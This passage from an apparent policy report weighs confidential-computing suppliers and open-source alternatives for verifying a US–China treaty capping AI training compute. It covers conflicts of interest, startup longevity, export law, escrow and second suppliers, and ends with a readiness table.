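No government is known to have commented on any of these firms as a treaty supplier, so the reactions described here are inferences. Washington would probably accept Fortanix and Anjuna most easily, since both are American and have dealt with its agencies or armed forces. Those ties would count against them in Beijing, which would likely assume that American intelligence could pressure either firm into adding a hidden function. Beijing should find Edgeless Systems somewhat easier to accept, because Chinese engineers could read and rebuild much of its code. But Edgeless is German, and Germany is an American ally, so Beijing might accept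 the code and still refuse to let the company's staff near its machines. Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese supplier.

Opaque is now in a worse position than any of them. Anthropic trains frontier models, so a cap on training compute would apply to it. If the United States used Opaque's software to show that it was complying, the records would come from software owned by Anthropic, one of the restricted companies. Beijing would certainly object, and so might Anthropic's American competitors. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* calls Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing the largest in history. The listing should make Anthropic's large shareholders easier to identify, but it does not resolve this conflict of interest.

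A Verifier would have to check other people besides shareholders. StartupCafe reports that Raluca Ada Popa, another of Opaque's founders, stopped being its president in December 2024 and now heads security for Gemini at Google DeepMind. Dumitrescu still calls her Opaque's president. Few people specialize in this field, and the leading AI developers employ some of them.

A Gulf state might want to host the neutral data center and would probably welcome technology developed partly in Abu Dhabi, but Beijing might not consider such a host neutral. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance*, the United States relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict. A country that gets its chips in return for political support could also come under pressure over a treaty.

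Export law is another risk, because American and European rules cover encryption software, although they largely exempt published source code. A closed product from Fortanix or Anjuna could therefore need a license that Contrast's public code would not. An American firm would find it even harder to help a state connect Huawei's accelerators, because the United States restricts dealings with Huawei. The American government could also put pressure on China by refusing a license for an urgent security fix, without openly leaving the treaty. The two states could reduce this danger by writing permission for updates, repairs and technical advice into the treaty.

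### A ten-year treaty and a five-year-old company

Opaque sold itself eight months after raising money at a $300 million valuation, and if 三村 is right, it is now closing. In an earlier deal, in February 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy Vercept, a Seattle startup whose desktop application, Vy, was due to shut down within 30 days, according to GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit for one of Seattle's standout AI*. If a treaty's supplier gave the same notice on day 20 of a 90-day training run, support would end on day 50. A treaty contract would presumably require more notice than that, but someone would still have to pay the engineers to stay.

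The other firms could face similar pressure. Insight Partners' history of Anjuna, written in April 2026, lists no funding round after August 2024. Anjuna's revenue may comfortably cover its costs, or the company may soon need more money or a buyer.

If a startup has a one in ten chance each year of closing, changing owners or dropping the product, the chance that it does none of these in ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With two such startups whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one lasts the ten years unchanged is about 58%. The real odds are unknown, but the parties to a treaty that depends on a single startup should plan for losing it.

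A company can also survive and move on from a product, as Edgeless Systems has done with Constellation. Anjuna, Fortanix and Opaque have all recently put AI agents at the center of their plans because their customers have money to spend on them. There is much less commercial demand for a record of a training run that would satisfy a rival government. The two states would probably have to pay for its development themselves and keep paying after the supplier's other customers had moved on.

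Large AI developers may take some of those other customers. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide customers' prompts and the model's answers from OpenAI even during processing. Edgeless Systems sells Privatemode on much the same promise.

All four firms also depend on a few chipmakers. If NVIDIA changed the format of its GPU reports, every supplier would have to adapt. If it stopped supporting an older generation, a startup could not provide the missing firmware fixes itself. Some chipmakers are also business partners. Intel's venture arm invested in Opaque, Anjuna belongs to NVIDIA's startup program, and Edgeless Systems and Fortanix both promote their work with NVIDIA. These ties give the startups early access to hardware, but a supplier might hesitate to report its most important partner's chip as unsafe to a Verifier.

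### Escrow, open standards and a second supplier

Under an escrow agreement, a supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases the code to customers after a specified event, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. For a treaty, these events should also include a change of owner, a refused export license and a failure to fix a serious flaw within an agreed time.

Escrow would help most with Fortanix and Anjuna, whose core products are closed source. The deposit would have to include the build tools and tests as well as the code, and engineers from both states should rebuild the product from it once while the supplier can still answer questions. Otherwise they might discover a missing file only after the company has shut down. The escrow agent also needs to be somewhere neither state's courts can block the handover. Edgeless Systems already publishes Contrast's code, so it would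 help more if the company gave permission to modify Privatemode, which the current license does not allow.

Escrow preserves only the last version of a product, and the states must themselves fix any flaws found later. Contrast has had a security advisory about every two months, so this would require a permanent team.

Open standards make it easier to replace one supplier's product with another's. Opaque's sale is an early test of how well this works. Dumitrescu quotes the company describing TRACE, the Weight Custody Manifest and several related projects as work that had grown beyond Opaque. Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* reports that the company's Agent Manifest standard and two implementations of it are public, and that TII is a founding partner. Another firm could therefore build a compatible product if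 Opaque closed. But Imran Siddique, who led Agent Manifest's development, was Opaque's chief platform officer, and it is not clear who would pay him or anyone else to maintain it. The quality of each product would also still depend on its developer.

A second supplier gives more immediate protection. Both products could check every attestation report from the start and raise an alarm whenever they disagreed, and the run could continue if one company withdrew. The states would have to do twice as many code reviews and updates, and choose two products that don't share components such as LUKS2 or Kata.

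None of these arrangements removes the dependence on chipmakers. The two states should at least obtain copies of the reference values and certificates for every chip in the cluster before training begins, so they can keep checking reports if a chipmaker's online service becomes unavailable.

### Attestation services and cloud companies

The chipmakers could do part of the startups' work directly, through NVIDIA's attestation service and Intel Trust Authority. A large chipmaker is also less likely to go out of business than a startup.

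Secret Network Foundation (2026), which represents a blockchain project, makes a good case for Intel's service. In an ordinary confidential cloud, the company that hosts a workload also signs the statement that the workload is genuine. Intel's service separates these roles. Customers of SecretVM, a hosting platform linked to the project, can have one machine checked against several policies and get a separate signed answer for each. Two rival states could each write a policy for the same machine.

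Intel is independent of the host, but it makes the chips and so is not independent of them. If an attacker forges an attestation report with a stolen Intel key, both states' policies may accept it. The foundation calls the battle to protect data in use "largely won" with Intel TDX, despite the TEE.fail attack and the extraction of Secret Network's own master key.

Cloud companies can offer a more complete system. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google's Confidential Space, which lets several organizations combine their data without revealing it to one another or to Google. By June 2026 it supported NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and could use Intel Trust Authority as an outside verifier. Lugani and Narjala, who work at Google Cloud, also report that Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its system for private AI processing, to Google's data centers. Apple has to protect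 its users' data on a competitor's machines, which makes it a closer parallel to a treaty than a hospital renting a server. None of the four startups has named an AI customer with comparable demands.

Apple can still sue Google or take its business elsewhere. Google also develops frontier models, so it has the same conflict of interest as Anthropic. In its own cloud, it would also control the building. Two states could use Confidential Space for a low-risk test, but they would probably not accept Google as the supplier, the host and a company subject to the restrictions all at once.

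### Open source, nonprofits and governments

The Confidential Containers project may be the most practical starting point for rivals that don't want to depend on a startup. Red Hat's *What are Confidential Containers?* lists Alibaba Cloud, AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and Microsoft among its members, so American and Chinese companies already share a public project. Chinese engineers could inspect and rebuild the code without asking an American supplier for access, though Alibaba's membership doesn't mean Beijing would approve it.

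Red Hat sells a supported version called OpenShift confidential containers, which became generally available on Azure in 2025 and now also runs on a customer's own servers. Red Hat released new versions in April and August 2026, less than four months apart, so a 90-day run could easily overlap with a release. Red Hat belongs to IBM and is far larger than any of the startups, so it is more likely to last, but it is still American-owned. The states could also use the open-source code without Red Hat and employ their own maintainers. Like the startups' products, the software would still need a training program with a token counter.

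The nonprofit OpenMined has more directly relevant experience with model tests than the four firms. Its 2024 pilot used GPT-2, but by August 2026 it had tested a commercial model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) covers a technical report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 others, which describes a live evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Trask and his coauthors know of no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator readable frontier weights so that the evaluator could protect its questions. The Flash-Lite test was much closer to a real evaluation than the pilot, but Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, so the test does not show that the method can handle the largest models.

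OpenMined's success depended on a willing developer, and a nonprofit might not have the staff to support a guarded facility for ten years. It could work with a larger company or teach a government institute to run the system. Either state might also ask who funds the nonprofit, as it would with a startup.

Two states could instead use Confidential Containers or their own code to build the system together, as American and Soviet teams did with nuclear verification equipment. TII, a government institute, has produced technology in this field that a commercial company wants to buy. With a joint team, neither state would depend on the other's supplier, but each would have to watch for flaws planted by the other's engineers. The project would also need years of work and a budget that survived changes of government. No state is publicly known to have such a system ready.

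### Matching suppliers to the three jobs

The ratings below are judgments. "Ready" means somebody has done a small or friendly version of the job, and "possible" means the main pieces exist but need substantial work. "Part" means the supplier could provide one useful component. No supplier is rated "ready" for a test between rival states.

| Supplier | Instrument the Prover's data center | Equip a neutral data center | Support a bilateral model test |
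|---|---|---|---|
| Fortanix | **Part:** checks reports and releases keys, but keeps no training record | **Possible:** has an air-gapped version and quorum approval, but its core products are closed | **Possible:** handles keys and GPU evidence, but has published no such test |
| Edgeless Systems | **Part:** issues certificates to approved workloads, but supports confidential GPUs in Contrast only with AMD processors | **Possible:** publishes Contrast's code for others to read and rebuild | **Part:** hides prompts from the host, but Privatemode cannot take an outsider's secret model |
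| Anjuna | **Part:** delivers secrets at launch, with little documented after that | **Part:** runs without Anjuna's own services, but its code is closed | **Possible:** Northstar serves several parties, and the Navy has tested Seaglass on H100s |
| Opaque | **Unsuitable:** a training cap would bind its owner | **Unsuitable:** its owner would have an interest in the result | **Part:** others can reuse its open standards, but its platform may close |
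| NVIDIA and Intel services | **Part:** check the chips' evidence, but do not count training operations | **Part:** NVIDIA offers a local verifier, but both companies judge their own chips | **Part:** NVIDIA's service checked the GPU in the 2024 pilot |
| Google Cloud | **Unsuitable:** could be host, supplier and restricted company at once | **Part:** has published open-source host software, but rivals would not use its buildings | **Ready between friendly parties:** Confidential Space supports joint work on Hopper GPUs |
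| Red Hat and Confidential Containers | **Part:** provide open attestation and key release, but no training record | **Possible:** both states could rebuild the open code and run it on their own servers | **Possible:** the key broker could serve both parties, but the scoring program is missing |
| OpenMined | **Unsuitable:** has shown no work on training clusters | **Part:** has a tested approval process, but relies on others for attestation | **Ready between friendly parties:** has run GPT-2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
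| Joint state-built system | **Possible:** nuclear verification offers a precedent, but no system exists | **Possible:** both states could control the design, after years of work | **Possible:** could adapt OpenMined's method or Confidential Containers |
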